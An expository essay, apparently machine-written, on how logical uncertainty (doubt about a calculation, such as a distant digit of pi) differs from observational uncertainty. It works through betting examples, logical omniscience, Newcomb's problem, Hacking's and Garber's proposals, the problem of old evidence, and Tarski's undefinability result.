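# How logical uncertainty differs from observational uncertainty, and whether the difference matters for decisions

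## A coin nobody has seen and a digit nobody has computed

Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from what a person already knows, such as the result of a calculation they could do but have not done. Observational uncertainty is the more familiar doubt about the world, which new observations could settle. The distinction concerns epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, because standard probability theory can represent doubt about the world but not doubt about a calculation. It also concerns decision theory, the study of rational choice, because people must act under both kinds of doubt, often in a single decision.

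Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a cup before anyone sees how it landed. Suppose someone else asks whether the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi is even or odd. Nobody knows that either. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the most accurate value of pi has 314 trillion digits, which a single server computed in nearly 110 days. The quadrillionth digit is more than three times as far out. There is a shortcut to distant digits of pi in base 16, but no comparable one for decimal digits. The digit may not stay unknown for long, since the 2022 record was only 100 trillion digits, according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*.

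A person with no further information might be exactly as unsure how the coin landed as whether the digit is even. The coin is fair, and five of the ten digits are even, with nothing to favour them over the odd ones. The person can find out how the coin landed by lifting the cup, but not by thinking about coins. With enough paper and patience, though, they could in principle calculate the digit in a sealed room, without learning anything new about the world outside.

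*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both kinds of uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. A person who knows which program the computer runs may still be unsure of its output, for either of two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which the person has not worked out. A laptop can find that digit in a moment, so logical uncertainty is not always hard to remove. The paper notes that most practical uncertainty combines the two kinds, since people are unsure how the world is and also unsure what that implies.

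A third kind, indexical uncertainty, is doubt about where or when one is, or which copy one is, when all the alternatives are real. Suppose two hotel guests wake up in identical windowless rooms, numbered 1 and 2. Each knows the whole arrangement but not which room they are in. Looking at the number on the door would settle the matter, so observation helps here as it does with the coin. But only one result of the coin toss happened, whereas both rooms exist and are occupied. A guest who reads the number learns their position in a world they could already describe in full.

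### One small bet

Decision theorists represent doubts of all these kinds by credences. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1, so the person above has a credence of 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in an even digit. To get from credences to a choice they also need utilities, numbers for how much the person values each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence in the state of affairs that would produce it. If act A leads to outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ in states S₁, …, Sₙ, then

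EU(A) = U(O₁)·P(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ)·P(Sₙ),

and the standard advice is to choose an act for which this sum is largest.

Suppose a ticket costs £4 and pays £10 if the coin under the cup shows heads, and that utility is proportional to money. The buyer gains £6 or loses £4, so buying has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = £1. Refusing has an expected value of £0, so the person should buy.

Now a friend peeks under the cup and reports tails. The friend is a little unreliable and reports the right face 80% of the time, whichever it is. The credences that the person held before the report are the prior, and the usual rule for revising them is conditioning: the new credence in a hypothesis H, after learning evidence E, is the old credence in H given E,

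P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The prior chance that the coin landed heads and is mistakenly reported as tails is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The prior chance that it landed tails and is correctly reported is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total chance of hearing "tails" is therefore 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and the credence in heads after hearing it falls to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The ticket is now worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−4) = −£2, so the person should decline it.

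It may seem arbitrary to turn ignorance into a number like this. The best-known defence is due to the statistician Leonard Savage, who began with a person's preferences among acts and derived the numbers from them. Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, explains the idea through a distributor who must decide how many loaves to buy without knowing whether it will rain. The earnings are these:

| | Rain | No rain |
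|---|---|---|
| Buy 700 loaves | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| Buy 800 loaves | $19.00 | $24.00 |
| Buy 900 loaves | $17.00 | $26.50 |

A distributor certain of rain should order 700 loaves, and one certain of a dry day should order 900. If the credence in rain is 1/2, orders of 700, 800 and 900 have expected earnings of $21.00, $21.50 and $21.75, so 900 is still best. Ordering 800 is best only when the credence in rain is between about 0.56 and 0.60. So a distributor who orders 800, and who values money in the simple way assumed here, acts like someone with a credence in that range. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet his axioms, which are conditions of consistency, chooses as if maximising expected utility with some personal probability over the states.

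The formula does not include the reason the person is unsure. A £4 ticket that pays £10 if the quadrillionth digit is even also has an expected value of £1, so the digit and the coin seem interchangeable.

### Why the axioms allow the one credence and rule out the other

The three axioms of probability break this symmetry. Under them, no probability is negative, any claim that logic alone guarantees has probability 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

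Suppose that A implies B, meaning that A cannot be true while B is false. Then B can come out true in two ways that exclude each other, either together with A or without it, and the third axiom gives

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term is not negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). This means that a reasoner who obeys the axioms is never surer of a claim than of what it implies. Now let A be a trivial truth with probability 1, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and let B be any theorem of arithmetic. A theorem cannot be false, so A cannot be true while B is false, which means that A implies B. So P(B) is at least 1, and since no probability exceeds 1, it is exactly 1. A reasoner who obeys the axioms must therefore be certain of every theorem, however long its shortest proof, and must give probability 0 to its denial. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner is certain of every logical truth, an assumption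 called logical omniscience.

The parity of the quadrillionth digit follows from the definition of pi by a finite calculation. If the digit is even, "the digit is even" is a theorem and has probability 1; otherwise it has probability 0. A credence of 1/2 is wrong either way, even though the person has no idea whether the digit is even or odd. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if a certain digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner who obeys the axioms and revises beliefs by conditioning) must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

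The coin does not have this problem. Neither heads nor tails follows from what the person knows, so neither has to have probability 1, and the two credences of 1/2 add up to 1 as they should.

The two credences about the digit also add up to 1, so the flaw in them is easy to miss. The usual way to show that someone's credences are defective is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person considers acceptable but that together lose money whatever happens. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails would pay £6 for a ticket on each, £12 in all, and collect £10 from the winning one. No bookmaker can do this to someone who is evenly split on the digit and pays £5 for each £10 ticket. But a bookmaker who computes the digit can sell that person only the losing ticket, just as a friend who had peeked under the cup could with the coin. The losing ticket on the coin would have won had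 the coin landed the other way, whereas the losing ticket on the digit could not have won in any circumstances. It is much less clear whether this difference should worry the buyer, who cannot tell which ticket must lose without doing the calculation.

A logically omniscient Bayesian also cannot become more confident of a theorem by working on it, because it already assigns the theorem a credence of 1, and conditioning never changes a credence of 0 or 1. Mathematicians become more confident this way all the time. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. That looks like a sensible response to evidence, but the standard theory doesn't explain it.

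*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the kind of reasoner that the theory does fit. Alexei is playing a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he already knows what every sequence of button presses would produce, so all his uncertainty is observational. To reason like this, he must carry in his mind every game he might be playing, fully worked out. He can do this only because he is outside the game and larger than it. People can't, because they are smaller than the world they reason about.

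A defender of the axioms can answer that they describe an ideal nobody meets, and that being unsure of a digit of pi is one more way of falling short, like being inconsistent. Savage saw why this answer is not quite enough. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to work out the digit, which would be foolish if the work cost more than the bet was worth. In the case of the £4 ticket, someone who knew the digit in advance would buy only winning tickets and so could expect 0.5 × 6 = £3 instead of £1, which makes the knowledge worth £2. No sensible person would earn that £2 with a calculation that needed more than three times the digits of the record run, so a better reasoner would also choose to depart from the ideal here. Savage wondered whether the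 theory could be repaired by allowing for the cost of thinking, and he suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox.

Others have since proposed weaker rules that let a reasoner keep a credence of 1/2 about the digit until the calculation is complete. If one of these rules is acceptable, the reasoner can use that credence to calculate expected utility, just as with the coin, but it remains open which formula for expected utility to use.

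### What to hold fixed when choosing

In the bets above, buying a ticket told the buyer nothing about the coin. In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960, a person's choice is evidence about what a box contains. In the version given in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a transparent box holds £1,000 and a blue box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing, and the person may take the blue box alone or both. The night before, a demon scanned the person's brain and predicted the choice. She put the million in the blue box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about outcomes, so it replaces P(S) in the formula with P(S | A), the credence in the state given the act. If the person is 95% confident that the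 demon predicted correctly, taking the blue box alone is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = £950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = £51,000. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcomes. The person's choice can't change what the demon did last night, so taking both boxes is worth exactly £1,000 more, whatever the person's credence that the million is there. Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Causal theorists reply that business-class passengers are also richer than the rest of the plane, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. Philosophers have argued about the problem for more than fifty years without agreeing.

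Updateless choice, which goes back to a theory that Wei Dai put forward in 2009, changes the moment from which one judges the options. A policy is a rule fixing what to do for each thing one might learn, and updateless choice means following the policy that looked best from the prior, even after learning which case is actual. With the friend who peeks, the prior value of buying the £4 ticket whatever the friend reports is £1. Buying only after a report of heads is the best policy, worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4) = £2. Conditioning also recommended not buying after a report of tails, so the updateless chooser and the ordinary one act alike here. They can act differently when the payoff in one case depends on what the person would have done in another. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor asks for money if a coin lands one way, and if it lands the other way gives a reward only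 to someone it predicts would have paid. The prior is clear for a coin but not for a digit of pi, because a reasoner who goes back to a state of ignorance about arithmetic has to decide how much arithmetic to forget. Demski and Garrabrant list combining updateless choice with logical uncertainty among the open problems of decision theory.

The kind of doubt made no difference to the value of the £4 ticket, because the coin and the digit had the same credence and the same expected gain of £1. But only the coin could have turned out differently. The person can also start computing the digit at any time, without making a new observation. If both kinds of doubt enter a decision as a number, can the difference between them still change the right choice?

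## Sorting a doubt into what must be observed and what must be worked out

A working test for whether a person's doubt is logical or observational is to imagine giving everything they already know to a calculator that has unlimited time and memory but cannot observe anything new. The doubt is logical if the calculator could settle it, and at least partly observational otherwise.

More exactly, let K be everything the person knows and C the claim in doubt. The doubt is logical if K implies either C or its negation, and observational if K is consistent with both. So the doubt about the quadrillionth digit of pi is logical, and the doubt about the covered coin is observational.

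A physical machine can raise either kind of doubt. Suppose a ball goes into the top of a sealed box, passes through a series of ramps and levers, and comes out on the left or the right. A person who doesn't know which mechanism is inside has an observational doubt about where the ball will come out. An engineer who has the full drawings but hasn't traced the ball's path has a logical doubt. Both might put the chance of "left" at 1/2, but the engineer could improve on that estimate by tracing the path on the drawings, without observing anything new. Some observational doubt about a real machine would remain, because the drawings don't show defects such as a worn spring.

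### Doubts that are partly of each kind

Poker players have both kinds of doubt at once. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares five face-up cards on the table, and whoever can make the best five-card hand from their seven wins. Suppose a player holds the ace of clubs and the king of diamonds, and the table shows the king of spades, nine of diamonds, seven of clubs, four of hearts and two of spades. The player cannot see the other 45 cards, so the opponent may hold any of 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 two-card combinations, and the player can learn which one only by observation.

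The rules determine which of the opponent's 990 possible two-card hands would win. The player has a pair of kings, and these table cards allow no straight or flush, so the opponent wins only with a pair of aces (3 hands), two pairs (78) or three of a kind (13), a total of 94. If all 990 hands are equally likely, the player's credence in losing should be 94/990, or about 9.5%. A player who has not done the count might guess 20%. Thinking can bring that guess down to 9.5% but no further, and only seeing the opponent's cards can settle who has won.

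A digit of pi in a position picked by a die works the same way. Suppose someone rolls a die under a cup and adds ten to the result to get the position. A £4 ticket pays £10 if the decimal digit of pi in that position is even. A buyer who has not worked out any of the digits has a credence of 1/2 in winning and expects to gain £1. The eleventh to sixteenth decimals are 8, 9, 7, 9, 3 and 2, and only two of them are even. Once the buyer works them out, with the die still covered, the credence falls to 1/3 and the expected gain becomes (1/3) × £6 − (2/3) × £4 = −£0.67.

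| Credence that the ticket wins | Die still covered | Die seen |
|---|---|---|
| Digits not worked out | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Digits worked out | 1/3 | 0 or 1 |

This doubt is observational by the test, because no calculation reveals how the die landed. Yet calculation alone can change the right choice from buying to refusing, while looking at the die doesn't change the right choice for someone who doesn't know the digits.

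Looking up a digit in a printed table is an observation, but the doubt it removes is still logical, because calculation would have been enough. The test is whether calculation could settle the doubt, however people settle it in practice. Looking can help with either kind of doubt, since a person can often read the answer to a calculation someone else has done, but calculation can't reveal how a coin landed.

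Suppose that one entry in a hundred in the table is a misprint, showing an even digit as odd or the reverse. A reader who started with a credence of 1/2 that a digit is even, and then finds an even digit printed, should have a credence of 0.99 that the true digit is even. Whether that entry is a misprint is a logical question, since the reader could calculate the digit and compare. What the table shows on a page the reader has not opened is an observational question, because nobody can calculate a printer's mistakes from the definition of pi.

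### A coin in a safe

Now suppose the covered coin is in a locked safe whose combination is a string of digits from far along in pi. The person knows the digits' positions but has not computed them. Once they have the combination, opening the safe and looking takes a few seconds, so nearly all the work of finding out which side of the coin is up is calculation. To the person, not knowing which side is up may feel exactly like not knowing the digits.

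Knowing the answer in advance is worth £2 to someone offered the £4 ticket, whether the ticket is on heads or on a digit, so they should pay to find out only if it costs less than that.

But the doubt about the coin is observational. After the person has calculated the combination, their credence in heads is still 1/2. It changes only when they see the coin, and if the door turned out to be welded shut, they would have learned nothing about how the coin landed. With a ticket on a digit, the calculation itself takes the credence to 0 or 1. So the effort needed to settle a doubt doesn't show whether it is logical or observational.

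A small change to the story makes the doubt about the coin logical. Suppose that whoever locked the safe placed the coin heads up if the quadrillionth digit of pi was even and tails up if it was odd, instead of tossing it, and that the person outside knows this. With unlimited calculation, that person could work out which way up the coin is without opening the safe. Their credence in heads is still 1/2, and the ticket is still worth £1.

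The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose a seller offers a ticket on a digit of pi, and a coin toss that nobody has seen decides whether "even" or "odd" wins. If the buyer's credence in an even digit is p, the credence in winning is

p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1/2,

whatever p is. The buyer can work out the digit and will still be at 1/2 until someone uncovers the coin. This arrangement has a practical advantage as well, because it protects the buyer from a seller who has already computed the digit and chosen the losing side to sell.

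Even an opponent's cards in poker can sometimes be calculated. Suppose a website shuffles its cards with a program that the player knows, and each shuffle is determined by a starting number, called a seed, with about 4.3 billion possible values. The player sees seven cards and knows where in the shuffled pack each came from. There are about 674 billion ways to deal seven cards in order, over 150 times the number of seeds, so usually only one seed will fit. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every seed, find the one that fits, and read off the opponent's cards. A player who can't do this still faces 990 possible pairs and a 9.5% chance of losing.

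### The case that there is no important difference

These conversions suggest that the distinction matters little for credences. In each one, the kind of doubt changed but the credence stayed the same, because the person was just as ignorant as before. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held that a probability only expresses someone's lack of knowledge. On that view, a probability about a digit of pi is like any other probability.

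The digit has only one true answer, which the laws of arithmetic already fix, but a coin that has landed also has only one true answer. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, says that, given all the air currents and muscular movements in the toss, the face that did not come up had probability 0. People still give that face a probability of 1/2 because they don't know about the air currents, and they can likewise assign probabilities to the digit because they don't know what it is.

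The person lacks a tool in both cases. More computing power would reveal the digit, and an X-ray machine that could see through the cup would reveal the coin. Each would reveal only one of the two, but it isn't obvious why lacking computing power should call for a different sort of probability from lacking an X-ray machine.

Conditioning, the ordinary rule for revising credences, also works on some logical questions, such as whether a very large odd number is prime. To check this, cryptographers pick smaller numbers at random and use each in a test that a prime always passes. If the large number is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers would make it fail. After one pass, someone who started with a credence of 1/2 that the number is prime should therefore raise it to at least 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8. After ten passes, their credence that it is not prime should be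 less than one in a million. However, the method relies on the random picks, and nobody has a similar test for the parity of a distant digit of pi.

### Whether a false statement makes a bet worth a fortune

According to the principle of explosion, anything follows from a contradiction. An argument on LessWrong uses this principle to conclude that a credence of 1/2 in a digit's parity leads to absurdity. Suppose someone is deciding whether to bet on a distant digit of pi and gives a credence of 1/2 to each of two claims, that the digit is even and that it is odd. One of these claims is false, and because it contradicts arithmetic, everything follows from it, including that the bettor will win $1 billion. So the bet seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $1 billion = $500 million, and the bettor should pay that much to take it.

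The argument can't be right as it stands, because it would also forbid betting on an unseen coin that has already landed. If the coin landed heads, then "if it landed tails, the bettor wins $1 billion" is true in the logician's usual sense, in which any "if" statement with a false first half is true. The bettor gives tails a credence of 1/2, so this bet also comes out at $500 million. But a false statement equally implies that the bettor loses $1 billion, so the same reasoning would make either bet worth minus $500 million.

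The bettor needs a conditional they can use before knowing how the coin landed. Expected utility depends on what the ticket pays if the coin shows tails, which the terms of the bet fix at either £10 or nothing. The fact that the coin landed heads is no reason to think the ticket would pay a fortune on tails.

A defender of the distinction can correctly reply that a contradiction can be proved from the false parity and the definition of pi, whereas none can be proved from "tails" and what the bettor knows. But the bettor could use such a proof only by finding it, and would then know the parity and no longer have a credence of 1/2. The explosion argument therefore only restates that such a credence is incompatible with logical omniscience, and gives an ordinary bettor no reason to avoid the bet.

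### What is consistent with the person's knowledge

The better argument for a difference is that only the doubt about the coin leaves more than one consistent alternative. A complete description of the world can agree with everything the person has seen whether the covered coin shows heads or tails. But any description that gives the digit the wrong parity contains a contradiction, even if finding it would take longer than the record computation of pi.

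According to LessWrong, people can imagine the coin having landed on its other side but find it hard to imagine a world in which mathematical facts are different. Imagination is a poor guide to the distinction, because people who picture tails don't picture the air currents and muscle movements that would have produced it. It seems unfair to demand a fully worked-out alternative only for the digit. But the distinction can be defended without relying on what people can picture, because someone could fill in the details of the tails world without contradiction, and nobody could do so for the world with the wrong digit.

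Conditioning can fail when the uncertainty is logical. Suppose a mathematician wants a credence in an unproved conjecture, given that the quadrillionth digit is odd. If the digit is even, there are no consistent possibilities in which it is odd, so the standard formula for conditional probability gives 0/0.

A simple repair is to apply the axioms only to what the reasoner knows. A reasoner then has to give probability 1 to a logical truth only if they have recognised it, and has to add the probabilities of claims only if they have recognised that the claims exclude each other. A credence of 1/2 in each parity now breaks no rule, and the formula no longer has to divide by 0. This repair is enough for a bet on one isolated digit.

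The repair helps less when statements are connected in ways the reasoner has not noticed. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, and then discovers that A implies B. The credence in A can't stay above the credence in B, so at least one has to change. But conditioning doesn't determine which, because the mathematician's original possibilities covered only whether A and B were true, not whether the mathematician would discover that A implies B. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet existed, in an abstract that appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2015).

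Planning around a logical doubt may also settle it. The owner of a ticket on the covered coin can spend all day deciding what to do after heads and what to do after tails, and their credence in heads will stay at 1/2 until they look. But suppose the bet is on whether White can force checkmate in three moves from a given chess position. Deciding what that bet is worth means studying the position, which may reveal the checkmate. The person therefore can't count on making a plan for each answer before finding out which is true.

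The distinction matters when a person must plan for several possible answers, or say what would have happened if a calculation had come out differently. It does not change the value of the £4 ticket.

### Quine's objection and the observation channel

The working test assumes a clear line between what follows from a person's knowledge and what depends on the world. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine attacked a similar line, which philosophers had drawn between analytic truths, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which also depend on how things are. Quine argued that attempts to define "analytic" are circular because they rely on the idea that two expressions have the same meaning, which is no clearer than "analytic" itself. He also argued that people test their beliefs against experience together,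 not one at a time, so when a prediction fails they can keep any particular belief by giving up others. In his view, no belief is safe from revision, including the laws of logic.

The record computation of pi suggests that learning from a calculation can depend on observation. Nobody has checked its digits by hand, so confidence in the last of them depends on believing that the processors and disks worked correctly. If a second server produced a different digit, people would change their minds about a mathematical fact because of something they had observed. This is a problem for anyone who wants separate rules for calculations and observations, such as learning only from calculations.

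One answer is that Quine's point is about how people come to accept a result, while the test is about what unlimited calculation would leave unsettled. A reasoner who never made a mistake and never ran out of time would not need the second server, but would still have to lift the cup to see the coin. Quine could reply that this assumes a fixed set of logical rules, and he thought those were open to revision too.

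Another answer avoids the question of meaning. It assumes an agent with a fixed prior over the ways the world might be and a fixed observation channel, such as a computer program that receives data through one input wire. Whatever arrives through the wire counts as an observation, and whatever the program works out internally counts as a calculation. This rule doesn't require a definition of "analytic", so Quine's argument does not make it unclear.

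This rule draws a slightly different line from the working test, because it counts a digit of pi that arrives through the wire as an observation even if the program could have calculated it. The line is also harder to find in a person. When someone reads a printed 7, light reaches the eye, and the optic nerve and the visual parts of the brain process the signal before the person recognises the digit. There is no obvious point in that process where observing stops and reasoning begins.

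Two agents may also classify the same information differently, because one calculates a product and the other reads it off a screen. This seems harmless if each agent decides alone, since each can apply its own rule consistently. It could cause trouble when each agent's best choice depends on how the other will respond to the information. Agents who can talk to each other, however, could agree in advance on how to treat such cases.

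## Putting probabilities on unproved statements

Anyone who sells a bet on a theorem for less than its prize is bound to lose money. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.6 in an unproved statement and sells a ticket for £6 that pays £10 if it is true. If the statement is a theorem, the mathematician pays out £10 and loses £4. Unlike someone who sells a ticket on a coin toss, the mathematician never had a chance of gaining.

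The argument relies on a link between credences and prices. According to Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, someone with a credence of p in a claim must be willing to pay anything less than p × £10 for a ticket that pays £10 if the claim is true. By the matching rule for sellers, they must be willing to sell one for anything more than p × £10. Someone with a credence below 1 in a theorem must therefore be willing to sell a ticket on it at a certain loss. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that a bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the other person doesn't.

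A second argument is about accuracy rather than money. Each credence gets a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Credences of 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails have a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 however the coin landed. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would lower the penalty to 0.32 if it landed heads but raise it to 0.72 if it landed tails, and no other pair has a lower penalty in both cases. But the parity of a distant digit of pi is the same in every consistent description of the world, so one pair of credences, either 1 in even and 0 in odd or the reverse, has no penalty in any of them. Credences of 1/2 in each are therefore certain to be less accurate than that pair.

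*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* describes a third argument that starts from the intuition that a rational person accepts every simple step of a deduction. A chain of simple steps can reach any logical consequence of what the person believes, so a person who never failed to take a step would know all the consequences. But a person with limited time can fulfil a duty to accept each step on meeting it without coming close to finishing every chain.

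### Implications that a person has noticed

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the best-known reply to the sure-loss argument in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). He proposed the simple repair from the previous section, in which only the implications a person has recognised constrain their credences.

Pettigrew explains why this is reasonable. In both the betting argument and the accuracy argument, an option is irrational if some alternative is better in every possible world, so the result depends on which worlds count. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, even a sensible bet on a coin toss, which would confuse the best choice with the rational one. Counting only the logically possible worlds is a milder version of the same mistake, because a person may not be able to tell which worlds those are.

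Hacking instead counts the worlds that are personally possible, meaning those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. The mathematician selling the £6 ticket has not ruled out a world in which the statement is false and the seller keeps the £6, so the loss is certain only to someone who has ruled out that world.

On this account, observing and calculating both rule out worlds. Seeing the coin rules out the worlds in which it shows the other face, and working out the digit rules out the worlds in which it has the other parity. Pettigrew gives the example of a logic student who is asked about Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, and grows more certain of it with each of the four rows of a truth table. It would be strange to call the student irrational for being unsure at the first row.

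Ruling out worlds also gives an answer, of a sort, to the mathematician in the previous section who had a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B and then discovered that A implies B. Suppose these credences came from the following distribution, and that after the discovery the mathematician rescales what remains, as in ordinary conditioning:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 0.3 | 3/7 |
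| A true, B false | 0.3 | 0 |
| A false, B true | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| A false, B false | 0.2 | 2/7 |

The credence in A falls to 3/7, or about 0.43, and the credence in B rises to 5/7, or about 0.71. Had the four starting credences been 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0.4, both would have ended at 5/9. So the full distribution determines the result, provided the mathematician learns only that the second row is impossible, but the starting credences in A and B alone do not.

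A weakness of Hacking's reply is that it may require almost nothing of an unreflective person. Someone who has not noticed that a statement and its negation exclude each other could have a credence of 0.9 in both without breaking any rule. Pettigrew answers that ignorance can itself deserve criticism, when the person could have removed it and the expected benefit outweighed the effort. An agent with unlimited memory and computation would not have the excuse that removing its ignorance took too much effort, so it would still be required to be logically omniscient.

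It is also unclear what counts as noticing an implication. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, propose a test that uses only bets. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if a hidden number is divisible by 3, and a seller offers to make it also pay out if the number is divisible by 6. A buyer who sees that every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3 will pay nothing for the change, so a buyer who offers 50p for it hasn't noticed the implication.

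The same person may recognize a mathematical fact in one setting and miss it in another. Many people could confirm that 17 × 23 = 391 but would have no idea what the factors of 391 are. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, therefore represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a particular kind of choice. This fits how people behave, but it means that a person's credence in a statement depends on the kind of choice they are making.

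### Discovering that a theory implies a known fact

Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity implies the observed figure, and this greatly increased his confidence in the theory. Conditioning can't explain why. If T is the theory and E is a fact with a credence of 1, then

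P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T),

so E cannot support T at all. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980, and it became known as the problem of old evidence. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, prefers to call it the problem of new explanation of common knowledge.

Ruling out the worlds in which T is true and E is false doesn't help either, because someone who is certain of E already gives those worlds no credence. Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that Einstein had instead learned that T implies E. He added the sentence "T implies E" to the reasoner's language as a separate claim with its own credence. The main rule is that the reasoner must be certain that if T and "T implies E" are both true, then E is true. Garber showed that a reasoner can obey this rule and still become more confident in T on learning that T implies E.

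They need not rise, but Jeffrey gave conditions under which they must. For example, suppose a physicist in 1915 has a credence of 0.2 in the theory. The physicist also has a credence of 0.3 that it implies the observed figure for Mercury, 0.3 that it implies a different figure, and 0.4 that it implies no figure. Suppose also that learning only that the theory implies some figure would leave the credence in it at 0.2. The credence that the theory is true and implies a figure is then (0.3 + 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.12. A true theory cannot imply a figure that the physicist knows to be wrong, so the whole 0.12 belongs to the case in which the theory implies the observed figure. On discovering that it does imply that figure, the physicist should raise the credence in the theory to 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4.

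The questionable condition is that learning that the theory implies some figure doesn't lower one's credence in the theory. A physicist who thought bold theories were usually wrong might reject this condition, and might then learn that the theory implies the correct figure without becoming more confident in it.

Garber's reasoner still has to be certain of everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". That is a heavy demand, since a truth table for 300 separate statements has 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Garber's rule also gives "implies" so little meaning that a reasoner can be certain that T implies U and that U implies E while doubting that T implies E. Another complaint is that the proposal explains why confidence rises at the moment of discovery, but not why Mercury's orbit is still evidence for someone who learned both the theory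 and the implication long ago.

### A smaller stock of sentences, or a measure of the shortfall

Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) gives the reasoner a limited stock of sentences. The reasoner's credences must respect an implication only if it can be proved using sentences from that stock. If the shortest proof of a theorem passes through a lemma outside the stock, the reasoner may have a credence of 1/2 in the theorem. This allows exact rules without requiring endless deduction, but it makes a credence depend on which sentences are in the stock. Adding the lemma can force the credence to change, even though the reasoner has learned nothing new about the world.

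In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Jay Kadane instead kept the standard axioms as the norm and measured how far someone falls short of them, by comparing the loss a bookmaker can guarantee with the size of the stakes. The mathematician with a credence of 0.6 in a theorem loses £4 on a £10 ticket. Someone with a credence of 0.9 would lose only £1, and so is closer to the ideal.

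With this measure, we can compare imperfect reasoners and say that some are improving. But it still treats doubt about a theorem as a defect, and people often can't work out their own scores. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that a digit is even is exposed to a sure loss of £1 if it is even and £9 if it is odd, and they would have to compute the digit to find out which.

A computer program that had to give equal credence to logically equivalent statements would have to prove them equivalent before it could assign any credences. In *On Learning to Prove*, Huang (2019) avoids this requirement by spreading credence over a complete list of possibilities, including some that are inconsistent in ways the program has not discovered. Equivalent statements can then differ in probability until the program finds the inconsistencies. The lists are far too long to use in practice. Even describing how two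 individuals can be related by "less than" takes 2⁵¹² possibilities.

### Certainty about all of arithmetic

All these proposals relax the ideal of logical omniscience. An alternative is to keep the ideal and have a computer approximate it, though there are proven limits on how well a computer can do this.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of probabilities for science that used a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and gave probabilities that people could in some sense access. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these two aims conflict once the language includes arithmetic.

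The first result concerns a probability function P that is certain of every truth of arithmetic. Give each sentence of arithmetic a number. Call P definable if a formula of arithmetic can describe a sequence of fractions that approximate P's value for each sentence, with the nth fraction no more than 2⁻ⁿ away. Now suppose that P is definable, and consider this condition on a number x:

x is the number of a sentence, and for every n, the nth approximation to the probability of that sentence is within 2⁻ⁿ of 1.

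Arithmetic can express this condition, which holds exactly when the sentence has probability 1. Every true sentence has probability 1, and every false one has probability 0 because its negation is true. So the condition holds for exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. For any formula F, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own number does not satisfy F. If F picked out the truths, this sentence would be true exactly when it was not true. P therefore cannot be defined in arithmetic. No program can compute P either, since every computable function can be defined in arithmetic.

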